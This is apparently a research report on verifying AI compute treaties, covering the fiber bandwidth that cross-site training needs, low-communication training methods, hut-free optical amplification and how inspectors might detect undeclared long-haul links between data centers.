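The quickest way to join a route is to lease a wavelength on it. The carrier installs transceivers at the two terminal sites, and nobody has to visit the huts because the amplifiers already boost every wavelength on the fiber. Lumen (2026) plans to sell wavelengths of 100 and 400 gigabits per second on NorthLine, a route from Seattle to Minneapolis that it expects to open by the end of 2026. It commits to a 20-day timetable for qualifying orders. Building a long-haul route, by contrast, takes years of planning and permitting, according to a Zayo executive quoted in *Zayo expands Corning fibre deal as AI demand surges* (Tarre, 2026).

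A customer that leases dark fiber needs its own amplifier in each hut. A Juniper Networks amplifier and its cooling would add about 225 W, or 0.2 percent of what a full standard hut draws. That is too little to stand out in an electricity bill.

Only a customer with many fibers is likely to change the hut itself.

| How the user joins | New equipment at the ends | Change at each hut |
|---|---|---|
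| Leases one or a few wavelengths | Transceivers | None |
| Leases one pair of dark fiber | Transceivers, filters and amplifiers | One amplifier, perhaps in a newly rented rack |
| Leases dozens or hundreds of pairs | Many racks of the same equipment | Several racks, and possibly a larger power supply or another building |

One customer may use more than one method. Microsoft's agreement with Lumen covers existing fiber, new fiber on existing routes and entirely new routes, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network*. A Lumen executive declined to say how many of Microsoft's data centers the network would connect. Outsiders may therefore not learn where the links end, even when both companies announce a deal.

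An operator can also send more data over fiber that is already lit. In a trial between Denver and Dallas, Lumen and Ciena sent 1.2 terabits per second on a single wavelength over 3,050 km without regeneration, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Submarine operators also upgrade existing cables. iAfrica's *Angola Cables Upgrades Transatlantic Capacity for AI Traffic* describes new transmission equipment for two of them. Customers will be able to buy anything from a 100-gigabit connection to a whole fiber pair. Angola Cables hasn't named the customers or published the capacity before and after the upgrade.

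An inspector inside a hut could learn somewhat more than one at the fence. A label on a rack might identify a tenant, and a test instrument could count the wavelengths on a fiber. The instrument couldn't measure the traffic, because transceivers normally send a continuous stream of light and fill gaps in the data with padding. The carrier's records would be more useful. For a leased wavelength, the carrier knows both end addresses and the data rate. For dark fiber, it knows where the fiber ends but not how much data the customer sends.

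### How much capacity training needs

The amount of traffic determines which of these methods an evader would have to use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a useful example, based on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Each gradient contains one value per parameter. In BF16, a common number format, a value takes up two bytes:

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB

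A site has to send this amount at every training step. The researchers consider ten seconds a reasonable order of magnitude for the length of a step, although actual times vary widely. There are eight bits in a byte, so the average rate is:

1.342 TB × 8 ÷ 10 s ≈ 1.07 terabits per second

Their figure of 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second is twice as high because it includes both the data a site sends and the data it receives. A fiber pair has one fiber for each direction, so the one-way rate is the relevant one here.

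Two wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second each would be more than enough for this traffic. The training run would use about 4 percent of the 25.6 terabits per second that a fiber pair can carry each way under OIF's 800ZR plan. The share would be smaller on the best experimental systems. Mediasat's *China Sets Distance Record for Hollow-Core Fiber Transmission* (2026) reports a trial in which China Telecom and its partners sent 64 terabits per second in each direction over 1,007 km. That trial was a record attempt with an unusual type of fiber, so it is a poor guide to the capacity of a working route.

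Each site adds up the gradients from all its chips before sending the total, so 50,000 chips produce the same long-distance traffic as 5,000 if the model and the step time stay the same. A larger model or a shorter exchange needs more capacity, as the table shows. The 10-trillion-parameter model in the table is hypothetical.

| Training run | Rate each way (Tbit/s) | 800-gigabit wavelengths | Share of one fiber pair |
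|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters, two sites, exchange spread over 10 s | 1.07 | 2 | 4% |
| The same model at twenty sites in a ring | 2.04 | 3 | 8% |
| 671 billion parameters, two sites, exchange within 1 s | 10.7 | 14 | 42% |
| 10 trillion parameters, two sites, exchange spread over 10 s | 16 | 20 | 63% |
| 10 trillion parameters, two sites, exchange within 1 s | 160 | 200 | seven pairs |

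Twenty sites need almost twice the data rate of two sites because the data go around the ring once to add up the gradients and again to distribute the total.

The one-second rows matter because chips may sit idle during an exchange. Training software can begin sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating others, so part of the exchange adds no time to the step. In the worst case, with no overlap, two wavelengths would need 6.7 seconds to move 1.342 TB, and each ten-second step would take almost 17 seconds. Fourteen wavelengths would cut the delay to about one second. Distance adds little delay, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km of ordinary fiber, a two-thousandth of the ten-second step.

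A commercial developer with billions of dollars of chips would pay for more fiber to avoid the delay, but an evader might accept it. Adding a few wavelengths, or overlapping some of the calculation with the data exchange, would bring the delay below the 30 percent extra cost that Scher and Thiergart considered affordable for a government.

### Training with less communication

An evader could also exchange gradients less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this with DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. They used the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each.

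In the ordinary run, the machines communicated at every step, producing a continuous stream of around 2 GB per second and more than 10 TB in total. With DiLoCo, they synchronized only once every 500 steps and exchanged about 100 GB in total. There was no traffic most of the time, with occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second.

The model still made progress in training, but a test with four older chips and a small model can't show how well the method would work for a frontier model at two large data centers. The hundredfold saving is also relative to an ordinary run in which the machines divided the model between them and had to exchange parts of it as well as gradients. Two sites with complete copies would not need to exchange parts of the model. The researchers say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could succeed with substantially less traffic.

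If the method worked at the size of DeepSeek-R1, traffic would fall enough for a single 100-gigabit wavelength to carry it. Synchronizing every 500 steps would mean sending 1.342 TB every 83 minutes, an average of 2.1 gigabits per second. If traffic fell only a hundredfold, as it did in the test, the average would be about 11 gigabits per second.

Both averages are also below the 25-gigabit limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so an evader could stay within the limit by sending the data slowly instead of in bursts. Inspectors would then need other evidence that the sites were working together.

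Such evidence is easier to get inside a data center. In the test, the DiLoCo spikes were obvious because machines that only answered users' requests exchanged about 10 kB per second. Making that comparison requires a monitor on the data center's own network. On a shared long-haul route, the same spikes would be mixed with other customers' traffic or hidden inside a leased wavelength, which stays equally bright at all times.

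### Which links need new fiber and larger huts

Some AI projects require construction, most obviously where a site has plenty of electricity but no suitable cable. Data Center Frontier reports that developers increasingly look for power first and work out the network connection later. For instance, Computer Weekly's *Nokia, t3 Broadband, Aureon team to deploy optical AI connectivity* (2026) describes an optical route between a data center in North Dakota and the Chicago area. It is easier to infer the likely user of a route to one remote site than of a route between two big cities, but the route could simply let customers reach the site.

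Very large training runs may need several fiber pairs, as in the last row of the traffic table. Developers may also split a single model between sites, which can require more communication than exchanging gradients. Data Center Frontier describes Nvidia's "scale-across" technology as an attempt to make data centers hundreds of kilometres apart work like one. Such designs could explain why a manager at Ciena, which sells the amplifiers, expects distributed training to need more of them than a hut can hold, even though one fiber pair has ample capacity for the DeepSeek-R1 example.

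But most new routes have far more capacity than any single training run needs. Lumen added over 2.2 million fiber miles along more than 2,500 route miles in the first eight months of 2025. (A cable with 100 fibers has 100 fiber miles for each route mile.) That averages about 880 fibers per route, close to the 864-fiber cables that Network Connex usually works with. The 8,000 miles in Zayo's April announcement amount to more than 15 million fiber miles, or nearly 1,900 fibers per route.

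Zayo is burying enough conduit for about 20,000 fibers, though it won't fill all of it immediately, its product chief told Fierce Network in *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI*. If operators ever lit all 10,000 pairs, the amplifiers at each amplifier site would fill 63 racks at the density Nokia advertises, or nearly three standard 24-rack buildings. Demand on that scale leads to larger huts and new power lines.

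Meta's planned Petal cable between France and the United States is on a similar scale. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) describes it as the first submarine cable that will deliver petabit capacity across an ocean. A petabit is 1,000 terabits, so Petal could carry several hundred times the traffic in the DeepSeek-R1 example.

These cables carry a mixture of traffic, including cloud storage, video, requests to AI models and copies of training data. Large cloud companies and telecom carriers made 95 percent of the long-haul fiber purchases in Zayo's 2025 customer data, according to Data Center Frontier, and both groups need capacity for much more than AI. In November 2026, Lumen's chief executive said AI was still a small percentage of traffic on the company's public internet backbone, although AI traffic had grown by more than 1,000 percent since April (Narcisi, 2026,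 *Lumen CEO*). That backbone doesn't include private fiber between data centers, where the AI share may be much higher.

A hut's size is a misleading guide to the risk that it carries an undeclared training link. A large new building most likely serves a cloud company or a carrier with hundreds of fibers. An undeclared link could run through an old hut on two wavelengths, without any construction.

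### How much declared construction there is

A suspect hut would have to stand out from a lot of ordinary fiber construction. Zayo said in August 2026 that it had projects underway on more than 15,000 route miles in North America. Its program with Nvidia covers over 8,000 of those miles and includes six new long-haul routes and additions in ten existing markets. According to Zayo's April figures, the new routes total 3,000 miles.

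There was no sign of a slowdown after the Nvidia announcement. On 24 August, Tarre reported that Zayo had secured a significant share of the cable it expects to need for the rest of the decade. Tarre and Tomás (2026, *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies*, 18 September) both describe the larger total as 15,000 "new route miles" by 2030. Zayo's own announcements include additions to existing routes in that total, so new trenches should cover fewer than 15,000 miles.

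Zayo hasn't published the number of huts, but it can be roughly estimated from the mileage. If huts are between 71.5 km apart, as between Umatilla and Reno, and 100 km apart, the 3,000 miles (4,800 km) of new routes would need about 50 to 70 huts. The full 15,000 miles (24,000 km) would have roughly 240 to 340 hut sites, though many of those on existing routes might need only new equipment inside the existing huts.

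Lumen's 176 amplifier sites were still under construction in September 2025, so the number could be quite different now. Demand has continued, with Lumen signing another $700 million of private network deals in the first three quarters of 2026, for a total of over $13.5 billion (Lumen, 2026). Some of the work will be hard to see from outside, because Lumen is using cable that fits twice as much fiber into existing conduit and has acquired long-term rights to conduit on 55 more routes.

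Together, the two companies may therefore have had work planned or underway at more than 400 sites. An inspector visiting one site every working day would need over a year and a half to see them all, and other operators are building as well.

Public announcements make the task easier, because an inspector could match most new huts to a named route and concentrate on the rest. But the published lists aren't fully reliable. In April, Zayo named Kansas City to Omaha as one of its six new routes, while Data Center Frontier lists Omaha to Chicago instead. An inspector with only one of these lists could mistake an ordinary commercial hut for an unexplained one.

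### What would raise the suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how little an ordinary hut adds. Suppose inspectors believe there is a 2 percent chance that a certain long-haul route carries an undeclared link between AI sites. They then find a hut on it. The new probability is:

P(link | hut) = P(hut | link) × P(link) ÷ P(hut)

P(hut | link) means the probability of finding a hut if the undeclared link exists. P(hut) is the overall probability of finding one, whether or not the link exists. If every long-haul route has huts and the inspectors always find one, both are 1:

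1 × 0.02 ÷ 1 = 0.02

Finding a hut leaves the estimated probability of an undeclared link at 2 percent. Finding more huts wouldn't change it either, because routes without an undeclared link have just as many.

A fiber route close to a data center is nearly as uninformative. In October 2026, AT&T's chief executive said that over 90 percent of mapped American data centers are within 10 miles of the company's fiber, and over 80 percent are within one mile (Keith, 2026, *AT&T Said It Added Record 769,000 Internet Connections in Third Quarter*). Even if every data center with an undeclared link were within a mile of AT&T fiber, being that close would be at most 1.25 times as common among them as among data centers in general. It would therefore raise a 2 percent probability of an undeclared link to no more than 2.5 percent.

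Evidence is useful when it is much more common on routes with an undeclared link than on other routes. The percentages in the next table are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Routes with an undeclared link | Other routes | Suspicion rises from 2% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hut | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| An upgrade within three months of an AI site's opening | 60% | 20% | 6% |
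| A new spur from the route to an AI site | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| No commercial customers | 40% | 2% | 29% |

The last feature changes the estimate most because a commercial operator has to advertise to sell capacity. A line with working huts but no carrier offering service on it needs another explanation. Railways, pipeline companies, electric utilities and armed forces also run private fiber for innocent reasons, so an inspector would need to rule them out first. An evader who leased a wavelength from an ordinary carrier would not produce this evidence.

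A spur is a short branch from the main cable to a particular site. Every large data center needs an outside connection, so a spur to one site is little evidence that it is linked to another. Spurs from the same route to two sites that a country has declared unconnected would be far more suspicious.

Timing can mislead in a similar way. If an operator upgraded each hut once every five years, there would be a 10 percent chance that an upgrade fell within three months of any given date. The chance is probably higher with so much construction underway, so the table uses 20 percent. Operators also time legitimate projects to match data center openings. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, Lumen agreed to build new routes for Prometheus Hyperscale, a data center developer that expects its first facilities in Evanston, Wyoming, to open in late 2026.

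The three unusual features are probably not independent. A private line built for one AI site would naturally have a spur to that site, no other customers and equipment installed just before the site opened, whether or not its purpose was legal. Treating the features as independent would raise the suspicion for a route with all three to 86 percent, which would exaggerate the case against it.

Even a confirmed link between two AI sites could have a purpose other than training a model together. Lumen is working with Emerald AI, which manages data centers' power use, on a system to send users' requests to whichever location has electricity available, though the companies are still exploring a pilot. If the approach spreads, many AI sites will have fast connections to one another without training a model together. Inspectors would have to measure the traffic at the terminal sites to tell which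 links are used for training.

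## Can a long link do without roadside huts?

A link of 200 to 400 km can run without a powered site between its ends if the owner accepts special equipment and, usually, less capacity. Longer links need powered amplifiers along the route, but instead of a hut, these can sit in a street cabinet, an electricity substation or a sealed case that draws its current through the cable. Operators use some of these methods where a hut is impractical, such as at sea or in the Amazon rainforest.

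A signal loses 40 dB over a single 200 km span of ordinary fiber. With the same launch power and amplifier noise as in the earlier examples, the OSNR is 13 dB, but an 800ZR receiver needs 27 dB. Launching much more power would distort the signal, so designers have to amplify the light before it becomes too weak or use fiber that loses less of it.

### Amplifying from the ends

Distributed Raman amplification uses the transmission fiber as the amplifier. A strong pump laser at a terminal site sends light into the fiber at a wavelength about 100 nanometres shorter than the signal's. A pump photon that meets signal light can lose a little energy to vibrations in the glass and become a copy of a signal photon. The pump often sits at the receiving end and shines towards the sender. Because the pump light fades as it travels, it amplifies the signal mainly over the last few tens of kilometres,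 before the signal reaches its weakest point. This adds less noise than amplifying the signal after it arrives.

*One Hop Beyond*, by Pelouch and Frame of Xtera, which sells Raman equipment, puts the maximum useful gain in standard fiber at about 25 dB. Above that, light scattering back and forth inside the glass starts to interfere with the signal. On long land spans, Pelouch and Frame expect a smaller module, with 10 to 13 dB of gain, to improve performance by about 4.5 dB. That would bring the 200 km example to 17.5 dB, still far too noisy for 800ZR.

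A high gain doesn't guarantee a high data rate. *Distributed Raman optical amplification in phase coherent transfer of optical frequencies* (2012) reports a laboratory test over a single 200 km span. The fiber and connectors lost about 45 dB, and Raman amplification recovered 32 dB of that. But the light was a single, extremely stable frequency meant for comparing frequencies between laboratories, and it carried no data.

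A remotely pumped amplifier gets its energy as light from a terminal site, so it needs no electricity along the route. Engineers splice a length of erbium fiber into the cable, as in an ordinary amplifier, but leave out the pump laser and electronics. *All-Optical Nonlinear Pre-Compensation of Long-Reach Unrepeatered Systems* (2021) analyses a 350 km link with such an amplifier 250 km from the sender and 100 km from the receiver. Each pump laser produces up to 200 mW. If the fiber between the receiver and the amplifier loses 20 dB, only 2 mW of that reaches the amplifier, so the amplifier can't be much further from a powered site.

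Submarine operators use these techniques on links of roughly 200 to 500 km, which they call "unrepeatered" because the cable has no powered repeaters. Pelouch and Frame say links can exceed 500 km, but with fewer wavelengths and a lower data rate on each. Past 400 to 450 km, powered repeaters usually cost less per bit. On land, the Brazilian operator TIM has used several remotely pumped spans in a 2,000 km network that follows power lines through the Amazon region. Most of that network's length still depends on powered sites, but they can be much further apart than usual.

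One long span can limit the performance of a whole route. Pelouch and Frame estimate that a span about 50 km longer than its neighbours, with 10 dB more loss, affects the OSNR as much as ten normal spans. Operators have also had no simple way to tell when a crew has finished repairing a broken cable, because the pumps shut down for safety when the cable breaks, and erbium fiber without pump light blocks the signal.

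### Glass that loses less light

Low-loss glass helps without extra equipment. The best solid-core fiber loses about 0.14 dB per km, so the 200 km span would lose 28 dB instead of 40 dB, and its OSNR would rise to 25 dB, only 2 dB below the 800ZR limit. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026), a review by two Huawei researchers, reports that the record low for fiber loss has fallen by only about 30 percent in four decades and is now close to the physical limit of the material.

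The benefits of low-loss fiber and Raman amplification don't fully add together. Manufacturers often give low-loss fiber a larger core, which lets it carry more power before the signal distorts but also weakens the Raman effect by spreading the pump light over a larger area. Pelouch and Frame give the example of a pump that provides 25 dB of gain in a standard core and less than 18 dB in a larger one. With pumps at both ends, the larger core reduces the link's gain by about 14 dB, and standard fiber may then perform better unless the operator installs stronger pumps.

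Raman pumps work on cable already in the ground, but low-loss fiber requires digging a trench for new cable or pulling it through an existing conduit.

### Fiber with a hollow core

Hollow-core fiber could change hut spacing more than any of these methods. Its light travels through air in the middle of the fiber instead of through glass. A ring of thin-walled glass tubes surrounds the core. Each wall reflects light back into the core, except at certain resonant wavelengths, where light passes through the wall and escapes. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks*, give these wavelengths as:

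λ = 2t√(n² − 1) ÷ m

Here t is the thickness of the wall, n is the refractive index of the glass (about 1.45) and m is a whole number. A wall 500 nanometres thick has its longest resonance at about 1,050 nanometres. Telecom signals, at around 1,550 nanometres, are far from that resonance, so they stay in the core. Smaller tubes nested inside the first ring reflect much of the light that still leaks out. More than 99 percent of the light travels in air, so the glass hardly scatters or distorts it.

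The loss fell from 0.65 dB per km in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022. In 2025, researchers at the University of Southampton and Microsoft reported 0.091 dB per km over a 15 km fiber. The lowest published figure is a laboratory minimum of 0.040 dB per km, which the Chinese manufacturer YOFC presented in 2026. Saber and Jiang give 0.10 to 0.15 dB per km for fiber in production.

A standard 120 km span of ordinary fiber loses 24 dB. With the same loss, a hollow-core span could be:

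- 160 to 240 km long with production fiber
- about 264 km long at 0.091 dB per km
- 600 km long at 0.040 dB per km

The last of these is calculated and has not been tested in a working system. Operators could go somewhat further by launching more power, because air distorts strong light far less than glass does. At a loss of 0.1 dB per km, an extra 10 dB of power would extend a span by 100 km, provided the amplifiers and connectors could handle it.

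Joints and impurities reduce these distances in practice. Microsoft's splices averaged 0.16 dB in one installation. With a splice every 2 km, the joints alone would add 0.08 dB per km, twice the loss of the record fiber. The best automated splices lose less than 0.05 dB, and future cables may need far fewer of them, since YOFC has made a single piece of fiber 91 km long. Inside Towers' *China Mobile Tests 800G Hollow-Core Fiber Cable* reports that a 19 km link between two Chinese cities lost 0.6 dB per km, including connectors and splices. At that rate, a 24 dB span would reach only 40 km. Connectors add a lot to the average loss per km on such a short link, but the result shows that installed cable can lose far more than laboratory fiber.

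Traces of carbon dioxide and water vapour in the core also absorb particular wavelengths. An absorption line that hardly matters over a few kilometres can weaken the signal by more than 10 dB over hundreds of kilometres. Operators can avoid the affected wavelengths, send data more slowly on them or give them more power, but each option reduces capacity or complicates the transmitter.

### What has been demonstrated

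Two laboratory experiments tested hollow-core fiber over very long distances. Hong, Ali and colleagues sent signals repeatedly around a loop of about 360 km at Microsoft, with spans averaging 120 km (*Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber*, 2025). Boddeda, Castineiras Carrero and colleagues sent signals over 6,660 km with fewer than 30 repeaters (*Sparsely repeated 21.7 Tb/s Net-Rate Transoceanic Transmission*, 2026). Saber and Jiang estimate that a conventional system would need about 100.

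A trial in China provides better evidence about installed cable. YOFC and China Telecom sent 51.3 terabits per second over 206.5 km of a live network, at 1.2 terabits per second on each wavelength, according to TechRadar's *Chinese firm's fiber trial hits staggering 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles*. Tom's Hardware's *China's hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles* reports that the link used only ordinary erbium amplifiers, with no remote pumping. These are the manufacturer's claims. If they are right, hollow-core fiber can already carry full commercial capacity without huts over a distance that would normally have one or two.

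The table compares these results with two systems that use ordinary glass fiber. In a laboratory, *133-Tbps 1040-km (13×80 km) Lumped-Amplified Transmission Over 22 THz in S-to-U-Band* (2025) used conventional 80 km spans and an unusually wide range of wavelengths. Fodero (2024), in *Fiber-Optic Amplifiers*, calculates the reach of devices that protect power lines and need to exchange very little data.

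| System | Span without power | Total distance | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fiber, *133-Tbps 1040-km* | 80 km | 1,040 km | 133 Tbit/s | Laboratory |
| Hollow-core, Hong and colleagues | about 120 km | 1,439 km | 25.6 Tbit/s | Laboratory |
| The same system | about 120 km | 2,878 km | 20.6 Tbit/s | Laboratory |
| The same system | about 120 km | over 6,000 km | 10.3 Tbit/s | Laboratory |
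| Hollow-core, TechRadar | 206.5 km | 206.5 km | 51.3 Tbit/s | Trial on a live network |
| Ordinary fiber, Fodero | 230 km | 230 km | 64 kbit/s or less | Calculation for a commercial product |
| Hollow-core, Boddeda and colleagues | 266 km | 6,660 km | 21.7 Tbit/s | Laboratory |

Only the three results from Hong and colleagues isolate the effect of distance, because they come from one system. Its capacity fell by 60 percent between 1,439 km and the longest distances. The other rows also differ in fiber, equipment and the amount of spectrum. For example, the 133-terabit system used 22 THz, more than four times the 5 THz in Doran and Ellis's example.

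Fodero's link shows that a long reach may be of little use if the data rate is low. The link tolerates more than 50 dB of loss because its receiver needs only a few billionths of a watt. But it runs at 64 kilobits per second, so sending one set of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than five years. In the example of two sites that spread each exchange over ten seconds, training needed about 1.07 terabits per second. All the hollow-core results are at least nine times that rate.

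Some hollow-core spans are longer than those in the table. *The Deployment of Hollow Core Fiber (HCF) in Azure's Network* (Forster, Gaudette and colleagues, 2025) cites research on spans of up to 301.7 km without a repeater. Tom's Hardware notes that spans beyond 300 km have carried far less data than the Chinese trial.

With 266 km spans, a 1,000 km route would need three powered sites instead of the usual nine to twelve. Part of the route could also be ordinary fiber. Saber and Jiang cite modelling of metropolitan and unrepeatered links in which ordinary fiber could replace 25 to 50 percent of the hollow-core fiber with little loss of performance.

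### How much hollow-core fiber is in service

Microsoft has the best-documented hollow-core network. In 2022 it bought Lumenisity, a hollow-core fiber company founded by Southampton researchers, and it has used the fiber in its Azure cloud network since 2023, according to *Microsoft Azure scales Hollow Core Fiber (HCF) production through outsourced manufacturing*, a 2025 post by the Microsoft employee frrey. In late 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella announced plans to add 15,000 km within 24 months. RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing* (2026) quotes him as calling low loss "absolutely critical" for connections between data centers.

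The confirmed total is much smaller. TechSpot's *New hollow-core fiber outperforms glass, pushing data closer to light speed* reports that about 1,200 km was carrying live traffic, and Saber and Jiang still listed just over 1,200 km in March 2026. DCNN's *Huber+Suhner expands Microsoft Azure fibre collaboration*, an April 2026 article about Microsoft's cable supplier, describes live links and plans for more regions but gives no length. Microsoft may have added a lot since then, but these sources don't show that it met its target.

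Even 1,200 km may represent very little cable. Forster and colleagues describe two routes between a pair of data centers in one city, each slightly over 20 km long and containing 32 hollow-core fibers:

2 routes × 20 km × 32 fibers = 1,280 km

The sources don't show whether Microsoft counts every fiber separately. If it does, this one project could account for the whole figure, and the planned 15,000 km would fill only about 470 km of the same cable.

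Both city routes are also short enough that ordinary fiber would need no huts. Speed is a major attraction of hollow-core fiber for cloud companies, since light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre through air and 4.9 through glass. DCNN says that hollow-core fiber reduces the need for amplifiers in some metropolitan networks. But no known deployment shows that an operator has removed the huts from a long-haul route.

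Other companies are at a similar or earlier stage. Amazon uses hollow-core fiber at a small number of sites, and YOFC and China Mobile have commercial links in China. The network operator Colt has used it to connect two of its locations in central London (Telecompaper, *Colt, partners complete HCF proof of concept on London network*). The analyst firm CRU considers large-scale adoption years away because of costs, production and the lack of supporting equipment (Kendall 2026, *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber*). *When Less is More* (Tornatore 2026) expects operators to gain much of the benefit by upgrading selected links, so many existing huts would probably remain in use for ordinary fiber.

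For now, a long hollow-core link would leave other evidence. It needs new cable, which only a handful of companies make, and crews have to install it. Microsoft's crews used compressed air to push their cable through underground conduit, working from access chambers a few hundred metres apart. An inspector who asked manufacturers about large orders might learn of a route before it opened. Asking manufacturers will become less useful if hollow-core fiber becomes an ordinary product.

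### Powered sites without a dedicated building

A route that is too long for a single span can still do without conventional huts. The simplest alternative is to put the amplifiers in buildings that already have power. Electric utilities commonly run fiber inside the wire that protects their transmission lines from lightning, and these lines pass substations. Fodero notes that a utility can use its communication equipment as a repeater wherever an intermediate site has power. Telecom Engineering USA claims in *The Strategic Advantage of Optical Amplifiers in Electric Utility Fiber Networks* (2025) that its amplifiers can cover more than 200 km between such sites, but the company is advertising its own products and doesn't give the data rate at that distance.

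Telephone exchanges, mobile network sites and railway equipment buildings could also host an amplifier. The outside of the building wouldn't change, and the extra electricity use would be hard to notice. Other evidence would remain, including the fiber connection, the equipment in the rack and any agreement with the building's owner. An inspector could start with a list of powered buildings along the cable route, which should be fairly short for a substation operator. A hut with no other purpose is easier to interpret once found, because an amplifier in a substation may serve the utility's own network.

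Amplifiers could also go in street cabinets, which telecom companies already use for local broadband equipment, with their own power supply, batteries and fans. One amplifier would fit easily, but cabinets heat up in the sun, have little room for spare equipment and offer less protection against vandals than a hut. A cabinet also needs an electricity connection or solar panels, and usually somewhere nearby for a technician to park.

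Underground enclosures are less conspicuous than roadside huts but harder to run. The chambers on Microsoft's routes contain only spliced fibers, which need no electricity. An amplifier needs power and a way to release heat, and its enclosure has to keep water out for years. Iraq's repeater stations may have been underground, which suggests that a state can operate such sites, but published accounts don't give their capacity or how often they failed. An underground site's lid, electrical connection and maintenance visits would still be visible in principle.

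Repeaters on submarine cables don't need a local power supply. Equipment on shore sends direct current through a copper conductor in the cable, and each repeater draws power from it. This method can power a system of about 100 repeaters across an ocean, so distance would not prevent the same arrangement on land. Before fiber, telephone companies used a similar method to power amplifiers in manholes, sending current through long-distance coaxial cables.

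A cable-fed system can power only a limited number of amplifiers. Pelouch and Frame say powered submarine cables hold far fewer fiber pairs than unrepeatered cables can. On land, an excavator that hit the cable could also cut power to the amplifiers, and a crew would have to dig up a failed repeater. Without huts, the evidence of a link would be the power-feeding equipment at its ends, the purchase of an unusual cable and the work of burying it.

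### Why carriers still build huts

Carriers build huts mainly because they sell capacity on many fibers, and the alternatives work poorly for cables with many fibers. With Raman amplification, every fiber in an 864-fiber cable would need pump light. A system powered through the cable could run amplifiers for only some of the fibers.

More fibers need more backup power. Running one 75 W amplifier on batteries for eight hours takes 0.6 kWh, about as much as a car battery stores. A building with 48 kW of equipment would need 384 kWh for the same period, not counting cooling. Smaller batteries and a generator make more sense there, but the generator needs fuel, ventilation and a secure yard.

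Repairs matter just as much, and they are easier in a hut, where a technician can work in any weather, test individual fibers and replace a faulty unit without disturbing the others. An operator that has promised customers reliable service will readily pay for that convenience.

A single-user link with one or two fiber pairs could use cabinets or shared rooms instead of roadside huts, and with hollow-core fiber a 200 km link might need no equipment between its ends. The owner would have to accept longer outages and little room to expand. A commercial AI developer might find that unattractive, because an interruption leaves thousands of chips idle. An evader might tolerate the delay, since training software regularly saves its progress and can resume after a repair.

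### What physics requires

A signal must reach the receiver well above the noise, so on a long enough route, energy has to be added to the light somewhere between the ends. That energy can come from a local power connection, a conductor in the cable or, for a few hundred kilometres, pump light in the fiber. None of the experiments covered 1,000 km without an intermediate source of energy.

Amplifier huts have a fence, concrete walls and a generator by commercial custom, and their usual spacing is also partly custom. A builder with one customer and a different fiber could space the amplifiers differently and house them in another kind of enclosure.

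## Are long links easier to detect than short ones?

A long link is clearly easier to detect than a short one if it has to be built from scratch, because the builder must place several powered sites along the route, where they stay for decades. Length makes much less difference when a long link follows an existing route, because it uses huts that already serve other customers, and a short link has no huts. The equipment at the two terminal sites is similar whatever the distance.

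### Four ways to connect two sites

The evidence an inspector can find depends on the distance between the sites and on whether the owner lays new cable or uses cable already in the ground. The table assumes ordinary fiber and standard huts.

| Link | Signs along the way | Signs at the ends | How long the signs last |
|---|---|---|---|
| New long link | Hundreds of kilometres of trench, land deals, huts and their power connections | New cable entrance, transceivers, amplifiers | Trench: months to a few years. Huts: 25 years or more. Land records: decades |
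| Long link on an existing route | Nothing for a leased wavelength; one or more amplifiers in each hut for dark fiber | Transceivers, a contract with the carrier, perhaps a new spur | Digging for a spur: weeks. Equipment and contract: as long as the link runs |
| New short link | Up to about 120 km of trench and access boxes, but no hut | New cable entrance, transceivers, perhaps amplifiers | Digging: weeks or months. Permits: years |
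| Short link in existing city ducts | Crews working at manholes | Transceivers, a lease for fiber or duct space | Crews: hours or days. Lease: as long as the link runs |

Huts clearly make long links easier to detect only in the first case, largely because they remain visible after the trench is filled. If inspectors began looking for a 700 km link five years after an evader finished it, eight huts would still stand beside the route. A short link of the same age would have left little more than old permits and a few access boxes.

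Huts on an existing route are just as durable, but they reveal nothing about a new customer.

A crew laying a new short link in a city works in plain view, and its permit usually names the contractor. But water, gas and electricity companies dig up the same streets all year, so an inspector would need a reason to single out one trench. Outside the city, a short link is harder to spot than a long one because there is less trench to see: 20 km is only a thirty-fifth of 700 km.

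Links through existing ducts are the hardest to detect, because the ducts hold so much fiber that one more lease between two buildings would be hard to notice. Data Center Frontier reports that Zayo bought Crown Castle's fiber business in May 2026, adding about 90,000 metropolitan route miles and 40,000 connected business locations. Demand for dark fiber in cities rose as much as twentyfold in some AI-driven markets in 2025, while long-haul demand doubled.

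The signs at the ends of a link don't depend on its length, so they matter most for short links. They only help inspectors who know where the ends are and can get inside. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centers, partly because these may be hard to detect. They also see promise in limiting the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users' requests but can't exchange gradients efficiently. Such a limit would work equally well on links of 10 km and 1,000 km.

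An inspector at a terminal site could also measure the link's length, because every 100 km of ordinary fiber adds about 1 millisecond to the round trip. An operator could add delay with a spool of spare fiber but couldn't remove any, so the measurement gives a maximum length. If the round trip took 8 milliseconds on a link that the host had declared as 50 km long, the inspector could ask the host to account for the other 750 km of fiber.

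### The chance of noticing at least one hut

A long link gives inspectors several opportunities, and a simple model shows how much these could be worth. Let p be the probability that inspectors notice a particular hut and recognize it as part of an undeclared link. The probability of missing it is 1 − p. If the link has n huts and inspectors notice or miss each one independently, the probability of missing them all is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so:

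P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

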